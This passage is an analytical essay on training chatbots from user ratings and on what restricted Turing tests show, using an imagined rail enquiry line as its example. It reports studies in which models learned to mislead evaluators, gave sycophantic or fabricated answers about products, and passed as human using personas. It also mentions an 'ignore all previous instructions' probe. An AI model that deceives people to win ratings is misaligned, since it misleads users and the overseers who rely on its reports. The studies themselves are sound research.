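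An enquiry line could develop a similar pattern. A commuter who mentions her season ticket probably knows the refund rules and would give bad feedback for a false "yes", while a tourist who asks what "off-peak" means probably wouldn't notice the mistake. If the program learned to use such cues, it could give commuters correct answers and tourists the answers they want to hear. The railway might not notice if it looked only at average accuracy.

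All the users in this experiment were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. The results show that a system can learn through training to exploit a weakness in the ratings, but they don't show how common such weaknesses are among real users.

In one task in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and human evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained the model with a reward model based on people's preferences between chatbot replies. Evaluators then approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although its accuracy barely changed. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. In a programming task, it rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. The trained model's fabricated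 evidence was more convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model never saw the passages. When they fixed both problems and used a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. The sign of misleading behaviour in the original training, a rising reward without rising accuracy, disappeared. They re-ran only one of the settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

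One of these faults is normal on an enquiry line, where callers rate answers without seeing the refund rules, much as the reward model scored arguments without seeing the passage. But the model in the original experiment often could not find the right answer, whereas a rail program can have access to the timetable and the rules, so it could give true answers if callers rated them more highly.

### Asking after the outcome

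In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the remedy from the refund example, which is to ask for ratings in hindsight. They trained shopping chatbots to advise simulated customers with a particular requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see the product details. One version learned from ratings that customers gave at the end of the conversation, and the other from ratings they gave after finding out whether the purchase met their requirement. Another model simulated the outcome without using the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot couldn't improve the outcome by exaggerating. In one example, the version trained on immediate ratings falsely said that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the hindsight version correctly said that none did.

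The researchers then tested the two versions with 200 people.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was higher the closer the product was to the cheapest suitable one. Both chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, so a shop that looked only at those ratings would have missed the difference between them.

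The participants were shopping to meet requirements the researchers had given them, and the chatbots' replies were written in advance, so real customers might react differently. Hindsight is also better at revealing false promises than false discouragement, because people who bought nothing received no further information and couldn't find out whether the chatbot had wrongly put them off.

The gains from learning directly from outcomes can also last longer. In Kongsilp's simulated shop, models that learned from the true result of each purchase rose from 13 to 62 points out of 100 in a week. After that, one that ran for a year stayed between 55 and 64. Models that judged their own attempts with the help of customers' comments peaked at about 52 and averaged 5 by the end of the year.

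### What callers can check

Callers can often check an operator's answers and give wrong ones low ratings. If the enquiry line invented trains, people would turn up at the station, find no train, and rate the line badly. How well this works depends on the question and on whether callers learn the truth before they rate the answer.

| Question | Pleasing but false answer | When the caller finds out |
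|---|---|---|
| "Is my train here yet?" (asked on the platform) | "Yes, it's just pulling in" | During the call |
| "When is the last train home?" | A later time than the real one | That night |
| "Can I get a refund?" | "Yes" | When the claim fails |
| "Is that the cheapest fare?" | "Yes, that's the lowest we have" | Possibly never |

Even a rating given the next day would come too soon to reflect the outcome of a refund claim, which might take weeks. A caller who overpaid and never heard about the cheaper fare may give five stars no matter when the railway asks.

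Even when a caller discovers the mistake, the bad rating may go to the wrong reply. A caller whose refund claim fails may ring back angry, hear a truthful explanation and press one. Training then makes the truthful explanation less likely but does nothing about the false promise that caused the trouble. To avoid this, the railway would have to connect the second call to the first.

Low ratings are still useful. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, even though thumbs ratings helped produce its sycophantic update.

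### Pleasing callers, sounding human and knowing about trains

Goodhart's law can also apply to how human a chatbot sounds. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot trained to be engaging. A reward model trained on user conversations gave version 12's replies the higher score 70.7 percent of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent. But in a test with real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9 percent. The chatbot had also begun using far more emoji, which can make a conversation feel warmer but seem templated and inauthentic when overused. The developers reduced them in later versions.

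Too much agreement might also reveal that an operator is a machine. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research which found that AI systems approve of users' actions in personal conflicts more often than people do, even when those actions are unsafe or unethical. Someone who compared many calls could recognise an automated enquiry line if it said "yes" far more often than any clerk does. A caller who hears one false "yes" has much weaker evidence, because human clerks make mistakes about refunds too.

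For the enquiry-line system, pleasing callers therefore overlaps only partly with knowing about trains. Commuters would give poor ratings to a program that regularly got departure times wrong, so high ratings are some evidence that it is right about things callers can check. They are little evidence that it is right about refunds or the cheapest fare. The railway could test those answers against its own fare rules, but if it trained the program on the results, the program would no longer be learning only from its callers.

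## What the Turing test shows when the subject is restricted

Suppose callers can tell the enquiry-line system from a human operator no better than chance. Good ratings were weak evidence that the system is right about refunds, but people usually take passing a Turing test as evidence that a machine is intelligent. Turing's reasons for thinking so depend on the interrogator being free to raise any subject, and callers to a rail enquiry line hardly use that freedom.

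### Turing's argument

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, presents the reasoning behind the test as two premises and a conclusion. If we write in Turing's condition that the questions may be about anything, the argument is:

1. A machine that passes the Turing test replies sensibly to whatever people say, on any subject.
2. Anything that replies sensibly to whatever people say, on any subject, is intelligent.
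3. So a machine that passes the Turing test is intelligent.

A sensible reply here is one that a judge could not tell from a person's, even if it is wrong. In Turing's specimen exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, then for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, then whether the respondent plays chess. The respondent declines to write the sonnet, takes half a minute over the sum and gets it wrong by 100. The first premise is plausible because a machine built to handle only poetry would struggle with the second question.

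The argument that passing the Turing test shows intelligence fails if the subject is fixed in advance. Passing with rail callers shows only that the program replies sensibly to what passengers say about trains. We could weaken the first premise to claim only that, but the conclusion would no longer follow, because the second premise is about replies on any subject. We would have to defend a new second premise, that anything able to reply sensibly about trains is intelligent.

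Most philosophical critics of the unrestricted test attack the second premise. Ned Block, for example, argues that a machine could in principle pass by storing a reply for every possible conversation. Shieber compares the critics' idea of intelligence to a cold, and the defenders' idea to fluency in Italian. A boy can fake a cold because being ill requires a hidden cause as well as symptoms, but nobody can fake fluency through an hour of perfect Italian, because speaking like that is what fluency is. The comparison with Italian favours Turing, but it depends on the conversation covering a wide range. A waiter can't tell whether someone who orders coffee in flawless Italian knows any other Italian.

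The philosopher James Moor proposed a more modest reading, in which the test only provides evidence for an inductive argument that the machine is intelligent. On this reading, passing a restricted test could still be evidence, though it is hard to say what it would be evidence of.

Turing described a restricted test in a 1948 report, two years before his famous paper. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes the passage. A rather poor chess player plays either another poor player or a "paper machine", a set of written instructions that a third person carries out by hand. Turing thought the first player might find it quite difficult to tell which he was facing, and said he had done a version of the experiment. Success would show that the instructions produce moves like a weak player's.

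### The first Loebner competition

On 8 November 1991, the Computer Museum in Boston hosted the first Loebner Prize contest. Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, had established the prize, and Robert Epstein of the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies organised the contest. Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, served as a referee and wrote his 1994 paper about what he saw.

The prize committee knew that no program of the time could pass an unrestricted test, so it added two rules. The judges had to keep to a single topic with each program and each hidden person, and they had to talk naturally, as they would with another person, without "trickery or guile". The committee recruited the judges and the hidden people through a newspaper advertisement and chose those with no special expertise in computer science.

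The plan was for ten judges to spend about fifteen minutes with each of six programs and four people. But the rented computers failed, so only two of the four people took part, and each conversation was cut to about seven minutes. Each judge ranked the eight parties from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were computers and those they thought were people. The committee had told the judges to expect at least two of each.

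On average, the judges ranked the two people as the most human. But five of the ten took Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", for a person. Two judges made the same mistake about a program that discussed troubled relationships, and one about a program that imitated a seven-year-old. That makes eight mistakes in sixty judgements of programs, or 13 percent. Three of the ten judges also took Cynthia Clay, who was discussing Shakespeare, for a computer. At least one of them thought no human could know that much about Shakespeare.

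The shortage of people probably added to the mistakes. With only two people present, a judge who followed the instructions and mistook a person for a computer also had to call a program human. Shieber thought this might explain one or two of the errors. Epstein replied that three of the five judges fooled by Weintraub's program had ranked it above at least one of the people.

The programs were much cruder than these results suggest. Weintraub's program picked up keywords and, like Eliza, repeated the judges' sentences with the pronouns changed. When a judge asked if it was trying to make things difficult, ending with "aren't you?", it replied with a garbled question ending in "aren't i?". Shieber thinks it did well because of its topic. Whimsical conversation is a style rather than a subject, and a program that talks nonsense in that style appears to be doing what it is supposed to do.

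He calls this strategy "PARRY's finesse", after Kenneth Colby's program that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts of PARRY and of real patients did no better than chance at telling them apart, perhaps because people expect paranoid patients to give irrelevant answers. Weizenbaum, Eliza's author, parodied the experiment by proposing a model of a patient who never responds, which would need only a typewriter with no computer attached.

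At a press conference afterwards, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, or asking the same question several times, but the rule against trickery prohibited both.

### Limiting a domain and limiting a task

Shieber's main objection is that the committee limited the domain when it should have limited the task. Finance is a domain, and withdrawing money from an account is a task. Engineers can build a machine for withdrawals and measure how often it gets them right, without asking for anyone's impression. A conversation about finance could still include an argument, a joke or a request for advice, so limiting the domain doesn't make the machine's job correspondingly easier. Shieber compares this to limiting one of Charles Babbage's calculating machines to even numbers, which wouldn't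 have made it any more successful.

The committee couldn't say where a domain ends either. It considered allowing anything a judge might say to a stranger in the next seat on an aeroplane. If the topic was Washington, "Are there any zoos in Washington?" would be fine, but asking whether the city was bigger than a breadbasket would be a trick. It would be odd to ask whether Washington had many marmosets but natural to ask whether its zoo did, though one referee thought the zoo question was no longer about the city. During the contest, a judge asked Clay why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson". She answered "His brooding" and went back to Shakespeare, while the referees worried about whether she had left the topic.

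Shieber concluded that the restricted test no longer serves Turing's original purpose, because a program can pass it without behaving intelligently, and that it arguably has no purpose at all. He also thought that the prize rewarded the wrong work. In his analogy, a prize for human-powered flight in 1492 goes to a man with springs on his shoes, and later winners build bigger springs. Weintraub won again in 1992 with much the same strategy. Limiting the task as well would not have satisfied Shieber, because other competitions that did so had drifted towards keyword-spotting and similar tricks.

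Daniel Dennett, the philosopher who chaired the prize committee, was kinder, writing in his foreword to Epstein (2008), *Parsing the Turing Test*, that the contests had brought important and unexpected observations to light. Shieber's complaint about prizes also depends on what programs of the early 1990s could do, but his logical point applies to any machine that passes by talking about one subject.

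### Upset, joking and confused callers

The railway could check the departure times given on the enquiry line against the timetable, but callers also say many other things while asking about trains, so the task is less limited than it looks.

Some callers talk about trains but need a reply that takes more than knowledge of trains. An upset caller may explain that she has missed her connection and her father is dying in hospital. A joker may ask whether the 8.15 is running today or walking as usual. A confused caller may want "the same train as last time, to my sister's". *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, in The New Atlantis, argues that the characteristic sign of thinking is a responsive answer, one that shows an understanding of the remark that prompted it, rather than a merely correct one. Reading out the next departure to the upset caller would be correct but barely responsive.

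The clerk's role helps hide the program's limits. Callers expect clerks to bring them back to the journey, so a narrow reply seems businesslike, much as an irrelevant one seemed whimsical in Boston. "I'm sorry to hear that. Which station are you leaving from?" is an acceptable reply to news of a death, a divorce or a lost dog, and "Which station is that?" is a sensible reply to the man visiting his sister.

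Stock replies fail when a remark changes what the caller needs. Suppose someone says, "There's a boy on the track at platform 4. When's the next train due?" The question is about trains and the timetable has the answer, but a human clerk would raise the alarm first. No rule about subject matter could exclude this call without also excluding ordinary ones.

Such calls are rare, so the railway could easily miss them in its results. Suppose the program's reply gives it away in one of every 500 calls it takes, and all other callers guess. Because half of all calls go to staff, the share of correct guesses rises only from 50 to 50.05 percent. Even with a million callers, that increase is no larger than the standard error. A program can therefore pass on average even though it fails badly whenever a call needs more than a stock reply.

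### Feigenbaum's test for specialists

Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, thought that a restricted test could be worth passing if the judges were good enough. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), he objected that the ordinary Turing test combines many kinds of ability into one verdict. A machine that could invent physical theories as well as Einstein would fail it if its everyday English was poor. He proposed testing the quality of reasoning in particular fields.

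The organisers choose three fields from science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, a judge who belongs to the US National Academies questions a computer and another member from the same field. The judge may set problems and ask for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague. The organisers may confine everyone to the technical language of the field to exclude ordinary conversation. The machine succeeds if the judge in at least one of the three fields cannot reliably tell it from the human.

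That pass mark requires repeated rounds. If each of the three judges could identify the machine 80 percent of the time and made only one choice, the machine would fool at least one of them in 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent, of tests. Feigenbaum allows for this by having further pairs of academy members play the game.

Feigenbaum's test limits the domain more strictly than the Loebner committee did, but it leaves the judge free to demand any kind of reasoning within it. Passing would show that a machine had extensive knowledge of a field and could reason with it as well as leading specialists, but not that it could hold a conversation about anything else. Feigenbaum calls expert systems "partially intelligent" even though he accepts that none of them would pass Turing's test.

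A similar test for the enquiry line might use experienced fares clerks as judges. They could ask why two tickets for the halves of a journey sometimes cost less than one for the whole, or how to get a stranded party home if a line floods. Callers seldom ask why fares are as they are, so their ratings would have done little to train the program to answer such questions. But rail enquiries are a shallower field than astrophysics. Many have a single answer in a database, so even a perfect score on those would show little reasoning. How much a restricted test can show depends on how much its subject demands of people who master it.

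### A sociologist among physicists

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, took a test like Feigenbaum's. He had spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time. He could discuss their work over lunch, but he couldn't do the calculations, help build the equipment or contribute to their papers.

*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports a test in which a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and a second gravitational-wave physicist answered them by email. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists then received both sets of answers without names and had to say which were Collins's. Seven said they could not tell, and two chose Collins as the real physicist.

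Nobody identified Collins, but only two judges chose an answer, and both could have been wrong by chance. The judges also read a finished exchange, so they couldn't ask either party follow-up questions about a weak answer. Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of a book by Collins and his colleague Robert Evans, points out that the rules barred mathematical questions. Collins and Evans had argued that physicists do not use mathematics when they talk in meetings or referee papers. The reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said mathematics was central to his work.

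In 2015, after some time away from the field, Collins tried a more elaborate version with eight new questions. Several groups answered them, and markers scored each answer from one to four without knowing who had written it, so the highest possible total was 32.

| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists |
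|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Three astronomers or astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |

To the specialists, Collins looked almost like one of their own, but the astronomers from their own department did not. Social scientists outside the subject gave everyone similar marks, with Collins slightly ahead of the physicists. The groups were tiny, but the pattern is what one would expect if recognising expertise takes expertise. Collins also asked two physicists from other specialities to mark the answers. One gave almost random marks. The other separated Collins sharply from the gravitational-wave physicists, and Collins suspects the second marker may have been reacting to style.

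Collins concluded that people can understand a practice by talking with those who do it, even if they never do it themselves. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call this ability "interactional expertise". Their boldest conjecture, which they invite others to refute, is that someone with only this ability could in principle match a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. *Experiments with interactional expertise* reports that people well versed in a specialist group's language could not be told apart from its full members, while others could. Collins's group also found that blind people were much better at posing as sighted than sighted people were at posing as blind. Blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives, but few sighted people spend much time among the blind.

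The Physics World reviewer doubts that such talk is worth as much as Collins and Evans claim, and would choose a physicist from another field over a sociologist who could pass the test to referee a paper on gravitational waves. The astronomers' score of 19 is weak evidence against this view, but answering short questions is different from checking a paper.

Collins insists that his game demonstrated genuine understanding and was not a hoax, which is believable partly because he had spent a decade talking with physicists who could correct him. The enquiry-line system has only scores from passengers, most of whom know less about the railway than its clerks do. So although a rail clerk doesn't need to have driven a train, Collins's result is less encouraging for the system than it might seem. Collins has also argued that computers cannot be intelligent because they cannot be socialised, meaning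 brought into a community's way of life as a child or an apprentice is.

Collins also found that his expertise faded without regular contact. In the 2015 game he was sure the physicists had misunderstood one source of noise, then learned that their view of it had changed while he was away. Other knowledge had never been written down. In 1996, the physicist Joseph Weber published a respectable-looking paper that claimed to support his earlier detections of gravitational waves. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it, because Weber had lost his credibility in the field. An automatic filter for physics preprints still accepted the paper in 2015. In *Large language models and scientific discourse*, Collins and Thorne use scientists' decision to ignore a fringe paper in this field to compare how people build knowledge with how language models gather data. A rail clerk may similarly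 know that when one depot reports a ten-minute delay, the train will usually be half an hour late. Ratings could teach the program to discount that depot's estimates only if callers gave them after their trains had left.

### Operators who follow a script

How well the program has to perform depends on the people it is compared with. Turing's paper machine was compared with a rather poor chess player, and Parry with patients whom nobody expected to make sense. On a telephone line, the human operators may be reading from a script.

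The operator that Bach took for a chatbot insisted that it was live, in exactly the same words each time. When he challenged it to type something instead of pasting, it replied with an obviously prepared statement that it could not engage in personal conversation. One reader of his post had worked in a call centre that forbade any word outside the script. Another, who ran two companies, had received legal advice that an employee who improvised might promise something the company couldn't honour, which could cost millions. A third had worked on a system in which a program began each chat and passed it to a human if the program got into difficulty, so a customer who guessed "machine" might have been right about only the first part of the chat. The human also had prepared replies to choose from.

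Reading from a script still takes some understanding. If a caller says, "I got on the wrong one and now they want money off me", the operator has to recognise that the call is about a penalty fare and find the right line in the script. A program that matches such an operator has shown that it can sort callers' remarks into the cases the script covers. That is useful and not always easy, but it is a small part of what people do in conversation.

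The operator can also do far more than the job requires. Shieber distinguishes between producing sensible replies on some occasion and having the capacity to produce them whatever the questions are. Even random typing could, with astronomical luck, get through one conversation. Scripted operators have the wider capacity but don't use it on calls because their employer tells them not to. Bach later saw signs of it when he managed to get other operators on the same service to type something unscripted, which he recognised by its brevity, its grammatical mistakes and its connection to what he had just written. The program matches what scripted operators say at work, which is no evidence that it has the abilities they leave unused.

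A railway could therefore raise its program's success rate without improving the program at all, by giving the staff a stricter script.

### Ordinary callers and determined judges

In a 1952 BBC discussion, which Shieber quotes, Turing described a version of the test that is closer to the enquiry line than his original game was. A jury questions one party at a time and sometimes gets a real man, so it cannot simply answer "machine" every time. The railway's callers also deal with one party each, but they learn what they have to decide only after the call, whereas Turing's jurors know it while they are asking questions.

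That difference probably affects what people say. Speranza (2015), in *Turing and Grice on rationality*, reports that Ayse Saygin studied transcripts of Loebner contests from 1994 to 1999 and found significant differences between participants who knew that computers were involved and those who didn't. An anonymous reviewer of Shieber's 1994 paper considered all of Turing's conditions necessary for a meaningful test, listing unlimited subject matter, unlimited time, a real exchange and an interrogator who knows that one party is a machine. The enquiry line fully meets only the condition of a real exchange.

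When ordinary callers can't tell the program from staff, the railway learns that the program handles ordinary business in the usual way. That may be most of what the railway needs to know to decide whether to let it answer the telephone. The railway learns less about the program's knowledge of fares, because most callers are like Collins's social scientists, who couldn't tell the experts apart.

A determined judge could learn more even by asking only about trains. She might ask about the same journey in two different ways, give a return date earlier than the outward one, or ask for "the train before the one you said was too early". She could also type gibberish or repeat a question, as Weintraub suggested. If the program successfully handled thousands of such calls from people who knew the fare rules, that would be good evidence of competence in rail enquiries, of the kind Feigenbaum wanted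 for science. It still would not restore Turing's first premise, because nobody would have asked about anything else.

If the judge did ask about something else, the result would depend on the clerk's instructions. In Turing's game, the hidden person tries to help the interrogator make the right identification. A clerk who was free to do that could say at least a little about *Hamlet*, which the enquiry-line system could not, so the judge would soon be able to tell them apart. But a clerk under orders to keep to the script would say, as the program does, that he can only help with train times. The program might then pass even with a determined judge, because the clerk could not show what else he could do.

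## Systems that have taken the place of human operators

The railway's trial is imaginary, but people have often talked to a program where they expected a person. What those encounters prove depends on whether the people knew a machine might be involved, whether they could ask their own questions, and whether the program had a task, such as booking a table, or only had to keep a conversation going.

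### PARRY and Cleverbot

Kenneth Colby's program PARRY imitated a paranoid patient rather than an operator. In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients…*, Colby and Hilf (1972) explain how it worked. The program searched each sentence for signs that the interviewer meant harm. An insult raised a number labelled anger, a threat raised another labelled fear, and a rise in either one raised a third, mistrust. PARRY then chose a ready-made reply from a list suited to the topic and the current levels. If it found nothing familiar in a sentence, it asked what the interviewer meant, went on with the same topic or started a new one.

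Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real patient by teletype. According to *Validation* (1974), a draft chapter by Colby, the psychiatrists learned only afterwards that one of the two might have been a program. Colby and Hilf kept this from them so that they wouldn't ask irrelevant questions. An assistant also helped PARRY by correcting the psychiatrists' typing errors before the program received their messages. When one psychiatrist asked whether the patient had been trying to avoid the underworld, PARRY replied that no one had any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist noticed that this didn't follow, and suggested that the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly.

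Colby and Hilf then sent transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one interview was with a program and the other with a patient, and asked which was which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right, or 51 percent. They put the same question to computer scientists, and 32 of 67 were right, or 48 percent. The website History of Information mistakenly gives 48 percent as the psychiatrists' score. With so few judges, neither figure is precise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the psychiatrists runs from about 36 to 66 percent, so psychiatrists in general might be somewhat better than chance.

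A more serious limitation of the test was that the readers, who knew about the program, couldn't ask anything. The interviewers could ask whatever they liked, but they didn't know about the program. Colby and Hilf accepted that PARRY would fail if informed judges did the interviewing.

Cleverbot, Rollo Carpenter's chatbot, replies with things people once typed to it. People who could ask their own questions tested it at the Techniche festival in Guwahati, India, on 3 September 2011. Physics Today's *Software passes Turing test* (2011), relaying a New Scientist report, says that 30 volunteers each had a four-minute typed conversation, half of them with Cleverbot and half with a person. Cleverbot was judged human 59.3 percent of the time, and the real people 63.3 percent.

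Fifteen yes-or-no verdicts can't produce 59.3 percent, since nine out of fifteen is 60, so the organisers must have counted something more than one vote from each volunteer. More than a third of the verdicts on real people were wrong, which suggests that four minutes was too short to tell much about anyone. Carpenter himself said that passing showed an ability to imitate intelligence and did not prove that the program had any.

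### Google Duplex

Google Duplex telephoned restaurants and hair salons to make bookings for users, so the person it might fool was the employee who answered. Leviathan and Matias (2018) announced it in *Google Duplex* as a system for "closed domains", which were narrow enough for engineers to explore thoroughly. It could not hold a general conversation.

Duplex relied on a neural network that Google had trained on anonymised telephone conversations. The network received the other person's words from a speech recogniser, along with features of the sound, the conversation so far and details such as the service the customer wanted. Another program read its replies aloud. The engineers added "um" and "uh", partly to cover pauses while the system was processing, and found in user studies that these hesitations made conversations sound more natural. They also adjusted its timing. People expect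 an instant answer to "hello?", so for such remarks Duplex could skip the main network and use a faster, rougher method that responded in under a tenth of a second. After a complicated sentence, a longer delay sometimes sounded better.

When Google introduced Duplex to a new kind of task, experienced operators listened to its calls and corrected its behaviour as it spoke, until it was good enough to work alone. After that, Duplex monitored its own calls and signalled to an operator when it met a task it couldn't complete, such as an unusually complicated appointment. An operator who hears Duplex mistake "four" people for four o'clock can correct it at once, whereas the enquiry-line system has no operators to teach it.

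At a Google conference that May, John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, said that Duplex passed the Turing test "in the domain of making appointments", though not in general (Peng, *Alphabet Chairman*). In the terms of the previous section, making an appointment is a task rather than a domain, so anyone can check whether Duplex did it properly by seeing whether the table is booked. A booked table doesn't show that Duplex passed as human, and Google's announcement doesn't include a count of how often people took it for a person.

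A year later, reporters found that people were still involved in many of Duplex's calls. In The New York Times' *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019), Google said that about 25 percent of calls began with a human caller, and that a human stepped in at some point on about 15 percent of the rest. That leaves about 64 percent that the software handled alone (0.75 × 0.85). Human callers made three of the four bookings the reporters secured. Google said it used human callers when, for example, it wasn't sure that a restaurant took reservations.

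In one of those bookings, a human caller was mistaken for a machine. Jimmy Tran, a waiter, took a call that his telephone identified as coming from Google Assistant, but the caller was a man in a call centre. The man had an Irish accent, and when asked if he was a robot, he laughed and said no. Tran said afterwards that the call had sounded "perfectly human".

The one booking that the software made alone is better evidence for Duplex. It introduced itself as Google's automated booking service, then repeated the date and party size while the restaurant's manager, Jin Park, pretended or appeared to be confused. When Park asked if there would be any children, Duplex replied that it was booking for a client and wasn't sure. Park said it was like talking to a real person, but he already knew that it wasn't one, so he was praising the conversation, not mistaking the caller for a human.

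### Sales calls with and without disclosure

Xueming Luo of Temple University and three colleagues tested how much it matters whether people know they are talking to a chatbot. In their field experiment, published in 2019 as *Machines vs. Humans*, more than 6,200 customers received a highly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. They were customers of a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times Compared to Some Human Employees* (2019). Some of those called by a chatbot never learned that it was one, while others learned at the start of the call, at the end of the conversation or after they had bought something.

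When customers weren't told they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. When this was disclosed before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7 percent, so the same chatbot with the same script sold only about 0.8 times as much as inexperienced workers. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, ended calls sooner and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The effect was smaller when they were told later or had previous experience with AI.

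The researchers counted purchases, so the result doesn't show what share of customers took the chatbot for a person. Some may have suspected a machine and bought anyway. But if most had recognised it, telling them at the start that it was a machine would have made little difference. A structured sales call also suits a machine, because the caller sets the topic and the customer mostly responds.

If callers react as people did in the experiment and give lower scores to anything they believe is a machine, their scores will depend partly on who they think is answering. A slightly artificial voice could lower the scores of good answers about trains. A program that learns from these scores would then be trained to sound human, even though no caller had asked for that. If the railway began telling callers that they were talking to a program, its old ratings would no longer predict the new ones.

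### Language models in a three-party test

Unlike these programs, large language models can talk about whatever an interrogator chooses, and researchers have tested them with games much like Turing's original.

Before that, an online game had tested language models under easier conditions, because each player judged one partner at a time and had nobody to compare them with. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with either a person or a language model playing a character. Players identified their partner correctly in 68 percent of games overall, but in only 60 percent of games against a bot.

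In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each interrogator exchange typed messages with a person and a program at the same time on a split screen. The interrogators knew that one was a program, could ask about anything, and had five minutes to decide which was human. The participants were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They played 1,023 games.

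The researchers gave some of the models only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, with some background about the game and recent news. Other models also received a persona to play, that of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers later repeated the test with fifteen-minute games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the program as the human.

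| Program | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| Eliza | 18% | 27% | 17% |

A program that nobody could distinguish from a person would score 50 percent. With its persona, GPT-4.5 scored 73 percent overall, so interrogators picked it as the human far more often than they picked the actual human. Without the persona it scored 36 percent. We know the interrogators weren't simply guessing because Eliza, a program from the 1960s, scored only 23 percent. Even that is surprisingly high, and some people chose Eliza because they thought an AI would never be so rude.

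The persona had a large effect by selecting, from the many ways the model could write, one that would seem human to these interrogators. It added nothing to the model's knowledge of the world. Jones and Bergen argue that the result still stands, since any program needs some instruction and developers could train the same manner into a model. They also point out that the human players had received no advice about playing an introverted nineteen-year-old, and might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had.

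Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12 percent. They most often cited writing style when explaining their choices. The most successful interrogators said something bizarre or told the other party to ignore all its previous instructions. Either would have broken the Loebner Prize's early rule against trickery, and few people calling a railway would try either. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because language models are trained on so much text about both.

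### Criticism and later tests

In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria criticised an earlier version of Jones and Bergen's paper. A typical conversation contained only about four messages from each side. Players earned nothing for a correct verdict, and they switched between questioning and answering, which could have confused them. Rahimov and his colleagues also thought that a rate above 50 percent showed a fault in the experiment, since a machine can't be more human than a human. Jones and Bergen answer that interrogators compare each party with their own idea of how people write, and real people vary in how well they match that idea.

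The critics ran their own test with a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B. In the easy version, judges talked for two minutes with a single partner, which was always the model. In the harder version, they talked to the model and a person side by side for five minutes. The person tried to help the judge, and both earned a bonus if the judge's verdict was correct. When the model had instructions to act human, judges identified it in 18 of 41 easy games (44 percent) and 22 of 31 hard ones (71 percent).

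That shows that conditions make a large difference, but not which one mattered, because the researchers changed the time, format and payment together. The model was also far weaker than GPT-4.5. In a study they cite by Temtsin and colleagues, conversations ran as long as people wanted, and interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo 97 percent of the time. But GPT-4 Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and the difference in models may explain as much as the difference in time.

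Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games address part of the criticism. Players couldn't finish early, and a typical conversation had 22 messages, but interrogators did no better than chance against GPT-5 or LLaMa-3.1. The researchers didn't test expert interrogators or pay for correct verdicts, and they suggest both for future work.

A small test in Finland removed the time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do badly because it had probably learned from much less Finnish than English, and because everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes, judges sent written questions to a person and the model and compared their answers. 17 judges identified the model correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided.

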